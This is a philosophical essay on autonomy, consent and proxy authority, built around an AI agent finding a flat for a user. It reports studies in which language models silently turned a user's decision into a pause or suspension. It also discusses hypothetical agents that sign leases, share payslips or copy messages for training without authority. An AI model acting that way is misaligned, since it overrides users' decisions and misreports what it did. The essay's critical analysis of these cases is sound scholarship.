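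Most people find this hard to believe, and Mele thought that the difference must lie in Beth's history. The brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she is practically unable to shed. An ordinary upbringing does not do this, even though we all got our first values from parents and teachers before we could assess them. Bypassing a capacity requires that the person already have it, as Beth did. A toddler has little capacity for critical reflection, and an ordinary upbringing helps to create it. Mele's view also allows a sudden change to be one's own. Somebody who sells his business after a week in a monastery may have changed as much as Beth did, but he changed through his own thinking.

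John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also look to history, though their subject is moral responsibility rather than autonomy. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998) they ask about the mechanism, meaning the process that actually led to the action, such as deliberation, habit or an irresistible urge. They set two requirements:

1. The mechanism must respond to reasons. If we hold it fixed and imagine that the person had different reasons, she must be able to recognise them in a pattern that makes sense, and to act on at least some of them.
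2. The mechanism must be her own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it. She sees that her choices have effects in the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or resent her for acting in this way, and believes both things on the basis of appropriate evidence.

People normally take responsibility for their own deliberation as they grow up. Beth did so for her original way of deliberating, but not for the process the dean installed, so that process is not yet her own on her first morning. It seems she could take responsibility for it later, once she has learned what happened. Fischer and Ravizza argue that if the brainwashers had implanted her acceptance of responsibility as well, it would not rest on evidence in the appropriate way. Critics reply that this argument depends mostly on what "appropriate" means.

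John Christman's test depends more on the person's own view of her past. In 1991 he proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process by which it developed, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may interfere with her ability to reflect. This seems too demanding for a violinist who loves the violin but whose father bullied her into practising, because she would have resisted that process. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman's test is instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on it in light of its history. The violinist can pass this test, because she can deplore her father's methods without feeling alienated from her love of the violin.

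Beth's case is harder for Christman to explain than for Mele. If she learned that she had been brainwashed, she might be horrified, but she might also be grateful, because she would be judging the brainwashing by the values it gave her. Christman can reply that this reflection is inadequate because the dean has tampered with the standpoint from which she reflects. That may well be right, but it makes the verdict depend on what was done to Beth as well as on what she would think of it.

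### Other people and narrow options

Some feminist philosophers think all these tests miss something because they examine one person at a time. Marina Oshana argues that autonomy depends partly on a person's actual standing among other people. A wife whose husband controls her money, friends and movements does not govern her own life, even if she wholeheartedly approves of the arrangement and was not manipulated into it. Oshana's view simply explains what is wrong in Beth's case, which is that the dean can remake her whenever he likes. However, it also seems to imply that a person cannot autonomously choose a life of obedience, as a nun or a soldier might claim to have done.

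On Andrea Westlund's more modest view, a person's commitments are her own if she is ready to answer for them when challenged, even if her answers are not good ones. A deferential wife may have thought hard about why she puts her husband's wishes first and be able to explain it. But if she can only repeat what he thinks, and does not see why anyone is asking her, her deference is not her own.

Poor options can also shape what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. After a year of looking at rents, Maya might likewise no longer want a second bedroom. Elster would ask how this happened. She might have deliberately taught herself to be content with less, and he thought that wants formed this way can be autonomous. Or the want might have faded without her noticing,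 because it was painful to keep. One sign of this would be that the want returned as soon as rents fell.

On Frankfurt's view, Maya's new preference is hers if she is wholehearted about it, and on Christman's it is hers if learning its history would not alienate her. Neither answer seems to capture what worries people about someone who has learned to want very little. But it would be at least as serious a mistake to say that nobody's adapted preferences are their own, because anyone who thinks that a poor woman expects too little would then have an excuse to ignore what she says. Serene Khader argues that many such preferences are sensible bargains, made by people who see their situation clearly and would accept something better if it were offered. An agent that overrode Maya's refusal of a flat because she had "only adapted" to cheap ones would need much more justification than a theory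 of how her tastes arose.

### Three decisions with an AI system behind them

An AI system can supply a decision that Maya merely approves, recommend one that she adopts after thinking about it, or change her tastes over a long period so that she later reaches the decision without its help. The accounts often disagree about whether the resulting decision is her own.

| Account | She approves the lease unread | She adopts a recommendation after reflection | A recommender formed her taste |
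|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers as a decision to trust the agent, if she is wholehearted about trusting it | Hers, if wholehearted | Hers, if wholehearted |
| Watson | Hers if she thinks it good to rely on the agent here | Hers if the choice fits her values | Hers if she thinks such things worth having |
| Bratman | Hers if she has a policy of relying on the agent | Hers if her policies let the reasons count | Hers if her policies let the taste count |
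| Fischer and Ravizza | Doubtful, though she may be responsible for the habit | Hers | Usually hers |
| Christman | Depends on how she would feel about what led her to press the button | Hers unless its origin would alienate her | Hers unless its history would alienate her |
| Mele | Hers unless the design bypassed her judgement | Hers | Usually hers, if she could still shed it |
| Westlund | Hers if she will answer for it | Hers if she can do more than cite the assistant | Hers if she will answer for it |

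### Approving without reading

When Maya presses "approve", she decides at least to let the agent go ahead. Suppose she has a settled policy of leaving leases to the agent, as other people leave them to a solicitor. Pressing the button then carries out her policy, and Bratman could count the decision as hers even though she knows nothing about the flat. Now suppose instead she has resolved to read every contract before agreeing to it, and presses the button only to clear the notification. She approves the same lease in the same way, but this time she acts against her own policy.

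Maya's approval fails the first of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements, because the process behind it did not respond to the reasons for or against this lease. She would have pressed the button just the same if the agent had sent a lease at double the rent. She may still be to blame for her habit of approving things unread, just as we blame a drunk driver, who cannot respond to the road, because he chose to drink. If so, it might be fair to answer her complaint about the damp by saying that she should have read the lease, but saying that she chose it would be a poor answer.

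The debate about autonomous weapons suggests that control requires more than the final say. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) discusses an account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, according to which a person also needs the right knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Maya had the opportunity to read the lease but didn't, so she lacked knowledge of what it said.

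The closest experimental evidence comes from *When History Overrides Intent*, which tested 360 American adults in July 2026. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to others. When a leading investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 participants, the assistant wrote one that only suspended the investment, without marking the change. The whole letter was visible in the chat. Forty-five sent it, eight sent nothing, and only seven sent a letter that cancelled the investment.

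Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On any of these accounts, the letter failed to carry out their decision. The other 34, who said they now wanted to suspend, are harder to judge. Afterwards, 42 of the 60 people who received the altered letter said they preferred suspension, but so did 26 of the 60 who received exactly the letter they had asked for. So the altered letter probably changed some minds, but many of the 34 might have changed theirs anyway. If the letter did change someone's mind and she now endorses her new view, Frankfurt has no ground for denying that it is hers. Mele would ask whether she had considered the change or accepted it without reflection.

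The experiment cannot settle that, because it measured people's intentions only after they had sent the letter, so it does not show who had noticed the switch. Participants who received the altered letter rated the assistant no higher on questioning their decision than those who received the right one. They were also acting out a scenario with a scripted assistant, and could ask for changes to the letter but not edit it directly. The switch was plausible, since language models did something similar in another part of the research. Six models each helped a simulated founder who finally decided to keep her company private. When asked for an email telling the board, they replaced her decision with a pause or delay in 36 of 90 runs, and carried it out cleanly in only nine.

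### Taking a recommendation

Suppose instead that an assistant recommends the flat in Mill Lane. Maya visits it, compares it with two others, thinks about it for an evening and takes it. Nearly all the accounts treat this like advice from a friend. The assistant suggested the flat, but she judged it for herself and could have rejected it. On Westlund's test, if someone asks why she chose Mill Lane and she mentions the light and the short walk to work, she is answering for the choice. If she can only say that the assistant ranked it first, she has yet to make its reasons her own. Christman would also ask how she would react to learning that the landlord had paid for the ranking.

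Studies of writing suggest that such reflection can be less independent than it feels. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%). In 1,477 of these, about a third of all cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. These answers do not show whether the AI version put into words what people already thought, or shifted their opinion slightly and then seemed to fit it well. The participants had at least written their own paragraph first, so they could compare the two.

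Writers who work with an assistant from the start often have no such draft. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combined interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Evaluating suggestions became a central part of the work, often before the writers had finished forming their own ideas, and they went on to develop directions the suggestions had set. They did not notice this influence, and they felt fully in control because they could, in principle, always edit the text. But being able to edit shows only that a writer could have rejected an idea, just as Maya could have read the lease. Mele's requirement is harder to apply here than in Beth's case, because the writers did judge the suggestions, but the suggestions affected which ideas they considered in the first place.

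*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measures this more cleanly, though for a much simpler kind of judgement. Participants looked at sets of twelve faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer, without knowing that the AI was biased, and could change their own. They changed it on 32.72% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Because they had already given an answer before seeing the AI's, the changes are clearly a response to the AI. But nobody's deep commitments depend on whether a set of faces looks sad, and it can be reasonable to defer to a second opinion about that.

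The largest body of evidence on decisions that people do care about comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or to actions out of line with their values, meaning deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences. One language model screened the conversations and another rated those that remained. Each of the three kinds received the most serious rating in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received at least a moderate rating for one or more of them.

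Many of these users asked what to say to a partner or relative, received a complete script, and apparently sent it unchanged without taking time to think it over. Some later expressed regret, and the published summaries paraphrase them as saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is almost exactly the alienation that Christman describes. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations, but no confirmed case of an inauthentic value judgement.

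The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers saw one conversation at a time and could usually detect this sort of harm only if the user recognised it and said so before the conversation ended. The figures would not include someone who sends a message and regrets it a week later, or someone like Beth, who has taken on another's values and is happy with them. In a separate sample of user feedback, conversations in which the researchers saw a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of "thumbs up" ratings than average. On Frankfurt's account this might be a sign that users were content to be guided in this way, but on Mele's or Christman's it shows very little, because people can approve of an influence without understanding it. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so a user may have been pleased with some other part.

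### Acquiring a taste

Imagine that Maya has spent two years scrolling through pictures of interiors on an app. The app shows her more of whatever keeps her looking, which turns out to be bare brick and tall windows. She had no view about brick before. Now she wants it enough to pay extra, and she chooses a converted warehouse without asking an assistant for help.

On Frankfurt's account, her choice is her own if she has no reservations about her taste. Watson would also ask whether she thinks such a home is worth having, or merely feels drawn to it in a way she considers silly. For Fischer and Ravizza, the taste is only an input to her deliberation. She still deliberates in the way she took responsibility for long ago, and she would presumably turn down the warehouse if it had no heating.

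Mele's account probably also counts her taste for brick as her own, although the pictures influenced her partly without her noticing. Her case differs from Beth's because the change took two years, left her other values in place and could be undone. She could have stopped scrolling, and she might tire of brick as people tire of other fashions. Her case becomes more like Beth's if the app is so hard to put down, or so dominates what she sees, that she has no realistic chance of reconsidering.

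On Christman's account, two people with the same history can differ in whether a preference is their own. If Maya learned that the app had selected pictures to keep her looking, she might shrug and say that she came to like jazz in much the same way, because her flatmate never played anything else. Another user might feel taken advantage of and stop enjoying the brick. The company that runs the app cannot tell from their clicks how each woman would react, and the women themselves may not know until they are told. Elster would want to see whether the taste survived a wider selection. If it disappeared after a month of other styles, the user might only have come to like what was on offer.

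The experiments with letters and faces are a poor guide to such cases. The letter experiment took the typical participant about 15 minutes, and a taste that forms over two years may behave quite differently from an opinion that changes in one sitting.

Slow influence of this kind also affects the version of Maya's story in which the agent acts on a correct prediction. A company can predict her choices more accurately by learning what she likes or by leading her to like what it predicts, and the improvement in accuracy looks the same either way. If the company that runs the app also provides the agent that accepts the warehouse for her, the agent's prediction may be correct partly because two years of the app's influence made her easier to predict.

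## What consent is and how far it reaches

Even if a flat fits Maya's deepest commitments, her agent may have had no right to take it for her without her consent. Philosophers broadly agree about what consent does but disagree about what a person has to do to give it.

### A power to change what others may do

Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) opens with someone desperate to reach the airport who asks to borrow a car. He has a duty not to take it, and the owner releases him from that duty by agreeing. Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), called such powers "remarkably magical" because they let us change one another's duties "by sheer exercise of will".

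This ability is usually called a normative power. Not every act that changes people's duties exercises one. A man who moves house may come to owe tax to a different council, but people do not usually move for that reason, whereas signing a will would be pointless without its legal effect. Joseph Raz built his definition on this contrast. As Murphy (2025) explains it in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, an act exercises a normative power only if we recognise its effect because it is desirable for people to be able to bring about such effects when they want to.

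On this definition, the power has to be worth having, but a particular consent or refusal need not be wise. An owner who lends her car to a terrible driver has consented as fully as one who lends it to a good driver. So when the agent overrides Maya's refusal, its developers cannot argue that consent exists for her good and that the agent may therefore pursue her good directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises a similar problem about patients who refuse a treatment that a reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. If consent only protected patients' health, it would be hard to explain why doctors should respect the refusal.

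Murphy doubts that normative powers exist apart from social practices. He thinks Raz moves too quickly from the claim that it would be good if people could bind themselves by promising to the claim that they can. A dean has the power to suspend students if the university's rules give it to her, even if a committee would use it better. Murphy is mainly concerned with promising, but if his argument extends to consent, people can release one another from duties only where a shared practice settles how they do it. There is still little shared practice about what a person permits when she taps "allow".

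Consent also removes only the wrong to the person who gives it. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, notes that it may not be enough to make an act moral. The traveller may still act wrongly if the owner's family badly needs the car that week. Acting without consent is sometimes justified. In an example from Keiser (2022), *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, taking a car to drive a sick child to hospital may be permissible even if it wrongs the owner.

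It is unclear whether software can owe anyone a duty. But the company that runs Maya's agent surely owes her a duty not to commit her to leases as it pleases, so we can ask whether she has released the company from that duty.

### A state of mind or a public act

On the mental view, consent happens entirely in the mind. Hurd identifies it with intending that the other person do the act. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) identifies it with waiving one's objection, and treats a nod or a signature only as evidence of the waiver. He compares consent to abandoning property. Suppose Jane decides she is finished with her lawnmower and leaves it in the drive, where she often leaves it anyway. If Jim takes it, believing it is still hers, Alexander thinks Jim has attempted a theft but not committed one.

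On the behavioural view, a person must express her consent. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, answers Alexander with the example of Harriet, who leaves her scarf at Ian's party. She decides it is not worth fetching, tells nobody, then changes her mind and asks for it back. The scarf seems obviously still hers, but she would have no claim to it if her private decision had been enough to abandon it. Dougherty concludes that people are free to change their minds until they indicate a decision, as with promises. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept this about promises but not about consent.

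Each view has trouble with some cases, and the behavioural view has trouble with cases where someone is willing but has not expressed it. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot contact his son and does not want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks the father has consented, although the son still wrongs him by taking the money without asking. On the behavioural view, the father's silent decision cannot have turned a theft into a permitted act. Dougherty replies to similar cases that an act can be wrong without being very wrong, and that acting without expressed consent is much worse when it is also against the person's will.

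A "yes" that the speaker does not mean is awkward for the mental view. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) describes one of Dougherty's more unusual cases. A man on a date wants to look generous, so he offers a stranger his hat. He also believes he can broadcast his thoughts, and he silently tells the stranger not to take it. On the mental view he has not consented, so the stranger wrongs him by taking the hat. The stranger is presumably blameless, but it is odd to say that he did anything that needs excusing.

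Many philosophers think consent requires both a state of mind and an attempt to communicate it, and some also require that the other person understand. Renzo objects that this last requirement would leave people's control over their own rights to luck, since an email giving permission may end up in a spam filter. Keiser thinks it is a mistake to look for a single answer, because a person's attitudes and behaviour can each make an act permissible, in different contexts and for different reasons. Renzo proposes that full consent needs no communication, but that the person who receives it must be sensitive to the other's state of mind. Without that sensitivity, consent is defective and leaves something to put right, for instance with an apology. Of these views, Renzo's is the most favourable to an agent that works out what its user thinks without asking her.

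### What makes consent valid

Even if a person does everything these views require, her consent changes nobody's duties unless it is valid. The usual conditions for validity are that she has decision-making capacity, acts voluntarily and is adequately informed.

Delirium, heavy sedation or advanced dementia can remove the capacity to make a decision. An AI system can create a similar problem by replacing a decision someone is able to make with one he is not. A man with mild dementia may understand "Shall I pay the gas bill?" but not a request to approve standing access to nine accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the requirements for refusing a medical intervention are often lower than for authorising one, so a patient's "no" can count even when she could not give a valid "yes". If the same is true outside medicine, signs that a user is confused give an agent reason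 not to rely on her approval, but do not entitle it to ignore her refusal.

Threats make consent involuntary, and so does some manipulation. If an agent withheld a tenant's own documents until she gave it access to her bank account, it would be coercing her. It probably would not be coercing her if it declined to search for flats without access to her email, because she could search in other ways. Repeated requests are harder to classify. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that time and fatigue affect how closely people monitor their agents. Someone who gives in to the tenth request of the afternoon may just be bored, and boredom does not normally invalidate consent. It would be different if the developer had designed the requests to wear people down.

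Ignorance and deception can defeat the third condition, but philosophers disagree about how much a person needs to know. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires fairly little. The person must understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Bromwich and Millum (2013) likewise argue that consent can be valid even if she does not understand everything that the party seeking it ought to tell her.

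When Maya approves the lease unread, she knows that she is approving something and could refuse. Whether she knows what she is consenting to depends on whether we describe it as "a lease" or as "these terms". Some philosophers think a real opportunity to understand is enough, in which case her approval may be valid if she could have read the lease. But an AI system can undermine that opportunity. If the agent's summary left out a clause making the tenant pay for repairs, Maya had some excuse for not looking further. The people whose assistant turned a cancellation letter into a suspension are a harder case. They could see the whole letter, but they had asked for a cancellation and had no particular reason to check that they had got one.

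### What a "yes" covers

Even valid consent permits only some acts. People consent to an act under a description, just as they act intentionally under one. A man who consents to a doctor touching his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose.

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty compares three principles for deciding what a person has permitted. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates them by asking whether a woman who lets a friend stay in her summer home has also permitted the friend to bring a dog.

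1. On the first principle, it depends on whether the owner intends to release her friend from the duty not to bring one.
2. On the second, she must also succeed in communicating that intention.
3. On the third, which Dougherty defends and calls the Due Diligence Principle, the owner must have consented to something and not withdrawn it. The friend's evidence must then sufficiently support the interpretation that the owner means her consent to cover the dog. This includes the evidence that the friend has a duty to collect, for example by asking.

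The principles give different results when people make mistakes. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while thinking of a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. It seems clear that the Labrador is welcome, even though she never intended to permit one. Dougherty takes such cases as evidence against the first two principles.

Suppose Maya asks her agent to arrange viewings after work. Later, while setting up the agent, she taps "allow" on a prompt that reads "Allow access to my accounts to help find a flat".

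- Maya understood that the agent would read emails from landlords and log in to her rental site. She also hopes it will send her payslips to any landlord who asks, but she has not told anyone this.
- The text covers every account she has linked, including her calendar, cloud storage and bank, but only for the purpose of finding a flat. "Access" might mean reading, or it might include acting.
- The agent then reads the emails, checks her calendar for free evenings, sends her payslips to a landlord, accepts a lease and copies her messages to its developer as training data.

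*Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that an agent that a user has authorised on her account can read, fill in forms, draft messages and coordinate whole workflows there. The software need not have any barrier between reading and coordinating workflows.

| What the agent does | Intention | Successful communication | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads landlords' emails | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
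| Checks her calendar | Not permitted, as she never thought of it | Not permitted | Probably permitted, given her request about viewings |
| Sends her payslips | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted until it asks |
| Accepts a lease | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Copies her messages for training | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The last row is the least controversial. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) uses almost the same example, an agent that scrapes training data for its model's provider, to show how an agent wrongs its principal by acting beyond its authority.

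The communication principle also requires someone to understand what Maya means. This is not a problem between friends, but perhaps nobody at the company ever sees her answer. In that case, unless the software's response counts as understanding, she has communicated nothing, even about the emails. Dougherty's principle avoids this problem because it depends on the evidence. But Woodard objects that it is very demanding to apply, because the parties must know which evidence each of them should reasonably accept and how much checking the stakes require.

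Ichikawa's deeper objection is that, on Dougherty's principle, a person's consent can expand without their doing anything further. A patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and it is unclear whether he means to include a biopsy. On the principle, he has not yet consented to one, but he will have done so once the doctor learns enough about how he speaks. In the same way, an agent could extend Maya's consent by searching her old messages for signs of what she meant. Ichikawa prefers to say that the patient either consented to the biopsy or did not, and that the doctor has a separate duty to check. This view seems better for AI agents too, because it separates what Maya permitted from how much the company has found out about her.

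### Blanket consent

A defender of the intention principle might say that Maya did mean to permit the calendar check, because she meant to permit whatever the agent needed to arrange viewings. People often consent to a class of acts without thinking of each one. A homeowner who tells a plumber to do whatever is needed to stop a leak has permitted him to lift a floorboard she did not know was loose.

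Such consent can cover acts that nobody could have predicted, as long as they fit a description that the person consenting understood. A patient may reasonably tell her surgeon to deal with anything dangerous he finds, since she knows roughly what surgeons do. It is harder to consent to whatever an AI agent may do, because users may have no idea of the range. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one request can set off a chain of smaller actions involving several services and other agents, so an agent told to book a restaurant may give the user's address to a company she has never heard of. If she does not know even what kinds of act she is permitting, she arguably does not understand what she is consenting to. She might still knowingly accept the risk, as people do when they book a mystery holiday, but this becomes less plausible as the range of possible acts widens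 and the stakes rise.

Even the broadest consent cannot waive other people's rights. If Maya tells her agent to do whatever it takes to get her a flat, she may have released the company from many duties it owes her, but not from its duty not to deceive the landlord with a forged reference.

### Withdrawing consent

Consent gives someone permission without binding the person who gives it, so she can normally withdraw it. Someone who has agreed to let a friend use her car can change her mind, but if she has promised to lend it, she cannot release herself from the promise. Doctors must likewise stop when a capable patient refuses a treatment, even if she has agreed to it many times before.

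The dispute over what counts as giving consent also applies to withdrawing it. If consent is purely a state of mind, Maya might end it by silently changing her mind over the Atlantic, and the agent would begin to wrong her with no way of knowing. On a behavioural view she has to express the change, but Dougherty and Ichikawa agree that the other party need not understand it. If she sends "stop" from the plane and the message never arrives, she has withdrawn her consent, though the company may not be to blame for what the agent does next.

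Withdrawing consent has practical limits too. It applies only to what happens afterwards, so it cannot undo a lease that is already signed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that other agents may carry on as if consent still applied. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, though most commercial agents do allow this.

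### Why a prediction of consent is not consent

In the prediction version of Maya's story, the agent may correctly predict both that she would accept the flat and that she would let the agent sign for her. But a correct prediction does not amount to consent on any of these views.

On the behavioural view, Maya has to do something that expresses consent. She has told the agent nothing, and her saved searches do not count. Raz's definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, requires her to act in the belief that her action will change someone else's normative situation, and that it will do so because she acts with that belief. Maya saved her searches to see more flats. She was like a visitor who walks past a notice saying that everyone who enters the park must keep its rules, and goes in simply to enjoy herself.

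Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle does not apply to Maya, because its first clause requires that the person has given consent, and she has given none. The principle gives evidence a large role, but only in settling how far an existing consent extends.

The mental view makes it easier for the agent to have Maya's consent. If she had privately decided to let it sign for her, then on Alexander's view she has already consented, and on Renzo's the consent may even be full, provided the agent responds to her actual state of mind. The agent's prediction would then be evidence of her consent. But if she never thought about letting the agent sign, she has neither waived an objection nor formed an intention about it. To count her as consenting, we would need something like the simplified definition that Keiser uses for illustration but does not offer as a serious account, on which a person mentally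 consents to anything she does not oppose. That definition would mean that people constantly give permission for things they have never considered.

A more accurate forecast would not change this. A normative power is meant to give its holder control, including the freedom to refuse what everyone expects her to accept. Harriet could reclaim her scarf because she had not yet committed herself, even if her decision to leave it was predictable. If an accurate forecast counted as Maya's consent, a company could exercise her power for her by running a model, and she could no longer refuse what the model predicted she would accept.

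The company therefore cannot defend the prediction version by saying that Maya consented, but it may have another defence. Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, separates actual consent from hypothetical or presumed consent. Hypothetical or presumed consent sometimes allows a person to act even though he knows the other person has not consented, for example because she is asleep, if he has no reason to think she would have refused. It is a further question whether this could justify signing a lease for a capable woman who is on a plane, and the answer may depend heavily on how accurate the forecast is.

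## Acting with a person's authority

Consent makes another person's act permissible, while authority can make that act count as one's own. A patient who consents to an operation allows the surgeon to operate, but the operation is still the surgeon's act. When a solicitor signs a contract to sell a client's house with her authority, the client has sold her house, even if she was asleep at the time. Maya's order and her mandate seem to give her agent this kind of authority, so the flat may be hers regardless of what was going on in her mind at eleven o'clock.

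### Authors and representatives

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account in *Leviathan* (1651), using terms he traced to the theatre. An actor speaks and acts under a commission from an author, who owns what the actor does. If the actor makes an agreement within his commission, it binds the author as if the author had made it himself. If the actor exceeds his commission, the author is not bound, so anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority the actor has takes a risk.

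Hobbes used this account to defend absolute government. Subjects who have authorised a sovereign without limit own everything he does, so a subject who complains that the sovereign has injured him is complaining about himself. This is hard to accept, but it follows only if the authority is unlimited. Hobbes noted that people who limit their representative's authority own only what they authorised him to do. He also thought that almost anything can have a representative. An overseer can act in the name of a bridge if the bridge's owner authorises him, but Hobbes had no reason to ask whether an object could act for its owner.

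Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied that anyone can represent another's will. In *The Social Contract* (1762) he wrote that a will is either one's own or someone else's, and that the English were therefore free only while they were electing Parliament. He thought a people can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. He was writing about lawmaking, and he allowed officials to carry out the laws.

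Rousseau did not extend this to private life, but if we do, Maya's order is harmless because the agent only carries out a decision she has already made. Her mandate looks worse because the agent, not Maya, picks the flat in Mill Lane. But unlike English voters, who set no terms for the laws that Parliament would pass, Maya willed something general by setting terms for her flat, and the agent found one that met them.

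Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist, thought Hobbes's account of representation was incomplete. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), she objected that it defines a representative simply as someone with authority, so we could never say that he had authority but represented people badly. In a fuller sense, representing people means acting in their interests and responding to their wishes. She added that a representative needs some discretion, or he is only a tool, and that the people he represents must be able to judge for themselves, or he is merely looking after them. An agent that chooses among qualifying flats to earn a commission has Maya's authority but represents her badly. In the prediction version, the agent may serve her interests well and still have no authority.

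### What each party has to accept

More recent philosophers have asked what has to happen for one party's act to count as another's. Kirk Ludwig, who works on collective action, has written about spokespeople. When a spokeswoman reads out a statement, her company has announced something, although a company has no mouth. Miguel Garcia-Godinez builds on Ludwig's work in "Proxy Responsibility", an article in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2026). On his account, an act by proxy consists of two events. The principal authorises the act and the proxy carries it out, each intentionally, and the principal is the author of the result. Everyone involved has to accept something:

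1. The principal accepts the proxy by authorising him, which transfers a power of her own. She can transfer only what she has. A tenant cannot authorise an estate agent to sell his landlord's house, and nobody can authorise a murder.
2. The proxy accepts the role, and then has to stay within the power it gives him. People can use a piece of paper as a banknote without its agreement, but nobody becomes a proxy without his own.
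3. Other people recognise who holds the two roles and what the proxy's act counts as. Journalists have to know that the woman at the lectern is announcing company policy and not airing her own opinions.

The third condition comes from Ludwig. None of the three requires the proxy to share the principal's reasons. For example, a company may announce a policy to reassure investors, while its spokeswoman announces it because that is her job. A proxy may appoint further proxies only if the power he received allows it, so an agent also needs Maya's authority to hand part of her search to another agent.

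The principal may be the author of an act described in general terms, but not of every detail of how the agent performs it. If the spokeswoman announces the new policy in insulting language that nobody told her to use, the company has announced the policy but may not be the author of the insult. Garcia-Godinez thinks the company may still have to answer for the insult, because the announcement was the company's own.

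Maya meets the first condition when she gives the order or the mandate. The other two are less certain, because it is unclear whether software can accept a role, and the landlord does not know there is a proxy. The lease came from Maya's account with her signature on it, and he accepts that she has taken the flat only because he believes she signed for it herself.

### The law of agency

Courts have been deciding such cases for centuries, usually in disputes over payment. Their rules concern agents in the legal sense, who may be people or companies. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), and English law is broadly similar.

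Actual authority comes from what the principal conveys to the agent. It is express if she states it in words, and implied if it covers what the agent needs to do, or usually does, to carry out her wishes. A woman who instructs an estate agent to let her house has also given him implied authority to show people round it. Under the *Restatement*, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has conveyed to him. An agent can therefore use evidence about her wishes to interpret an instruction, but the evidence does not give him authority if she has conveyed nothing.

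Apparent authority comes from what the principal conveys to the third party. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), the directors of a property company let one of them, Kapoor, act as managing director although they had never appointed him to the post. He hired a firm of architects, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay their fees. The principal must have done or tolerated something that made the agent's authority believable, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. But the principal need not have wanted the transaction, because the rule protects people who reasonably trusted appearances for which she was responsible.

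An agent who has neither kind of authority does not bind the principal and may have to compensate the third party himself. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent signed an agreement to lease out a farm on terms that the owner had not authorised. The tenant recovered his losses from the agent's estate, because anyone who signs for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so.

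Agents also owe their principals a duty of loyalty. In a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2014, a firm negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors and took a €10 million fee from the seller without properly telling them. The court held that the money belonged to the investors, even though they had got the hotel they wanted. Garcia-Godinez thinks that a proxy as such has no duty to act in the principal's best interests, and that this distinguishes proxies from legal agents. On this point the law is closer to Pitkin. If Maya's agent chose the Mill Lane flat because its owner paid a commission, she would have a complaint against whoever owed her loyalty, even if the flat met all her terms.

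Finally, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards. The law then treats the act as if the agent had had authority all along, provided that certain conditions hold:

- The agent must have acted on the principal's behalf, and in English law he must also have said so. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a merchant with authority to buy wheat up to a certain price paid more and bought it in his own name, privately intending it for himself and his principals jointly. They approved, then changed their minds, and the House of Lords held that their approval had not bound them.
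- The principal must have the capacity to make the decision and must know the important facts.
- She must adopt the whole transaction. She cannot keep the parts she likes and reject the rest.
- She must act in time. In American law the third party can withdraw before she ratifies. An English court took the opposite view in *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), and held a man to an offer that he had withdrawn before the other side ratified its acceptance.

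### Software that makes contracts

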